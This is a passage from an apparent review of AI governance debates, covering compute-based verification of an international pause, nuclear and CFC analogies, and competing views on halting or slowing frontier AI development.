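The task would also become harder every year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. If a dangerous model took 100,000 chips today, it would take about 33,000 after one year and about 410 after five. Inspectors who began with a few huge sites would eventually have to watch small businesses. The paper therefore proposes restricting some AI research too, though research is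 much harder to observe than a building full of chips.

An agreement on CFCs could also work despite some cheating, because a small illegal factory does a small amount of damage. The danger from AI may not be proportional to the amount of cheating. AI Impacts points out that if a single powerful system could threaten the whole world, controls as successful as those on nuclear power would not be enough.

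### What people conclude

Maas and AI Impacts find the precedents weak but real. Maas thinks states have shown more restraint than their interests would predict, and that lawyers should study how to encourage it as a backup in case AI proves too dangerous. AI Impacts suggests copying the incentives of drug and nuclear regulators, who resist pressure to approve things because they get blamed when something they approved goes wrong and get little credit when it goes well. These incentives could be useful for AI, but they could also block safe and valuable systems, as AI Impacts thinks they have done with nuclear power.

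Analogies can also be useful where the cases differ. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear weapons and nuclear power. One recurring lesson comes from the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of nuclear technology. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. Chinese leaders could object for the same reason to an AI treaty that froze the American lead.

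Those who want a halt think the danger justifies an unprecedented effort. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four futures: an international halt, an American government project to win the race, light regulation, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as low only with a halt, which might have to last decades. They would first build the laws, monitoring and technology needed for a halt (an "off switch"), so that governments could stop once they agreed to. Lifland hopes that an immediate pause would show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

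A halt would also need a way to end. Finke recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation would set the conditions for resuming development. A country could leave in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. That is roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started building one.

Amodei wants to slow AI development without halting it or waiting for a treaty. He would start with American law, keep restricting chip exports to China, and seek cooperation with its government on safety. One of his proposals would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He disagrees with Amodei mainly over how much time safety requires. National rules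 and a modest American lead might provide much of that time if one or two years are enough, but if safety takes many years, no American lead is long enough and a slowdown cannot work without China.

Carlsmith estimates how much another year's delay must reduce the risk from AI to be worthwhile. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the annual risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would end both risks, the reduction needed is somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks the first few years of delay would easily achieve that, but later years might not, so he objects to demands for near-certainty before work resumes.

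Opponents of slowing down give different reasons. The magazine Reason (2023) quotes Sam Altman's argument that releasing weaker systems lets people learn and adapt, so nobody has to get a powerful one right at the first attempt. That is a good argument for releasing models gradually, but it doesn't require companies to build the next one as fast as they can, and Altman has since supported pacing. Human Progress, a site that celebrates economic growth, and Grace draw opposite lessons from history. The site argues that medieval China lost its technological lead because it valued stability too highly.

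Others fear the state power that enforcing a pause would require. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* quotes Matthew Barnett's view that an indefinite pause would need "a worldwide police state", and Nora Belrose's that a government able to enforce one could become a permanent tyranny. The essay replies that American nuclear power stalled for decades under heavy regulation while the rest of the economy kept growing. But nuclear plants are large and need rare materials, so governments can easily police them without watching ordinary people. AI is similar only while dangerous models need huge data centres. If the computing they need keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a short pause would require inspecting a few companies, but one lasting decades could require watching almost anyone with a computer.
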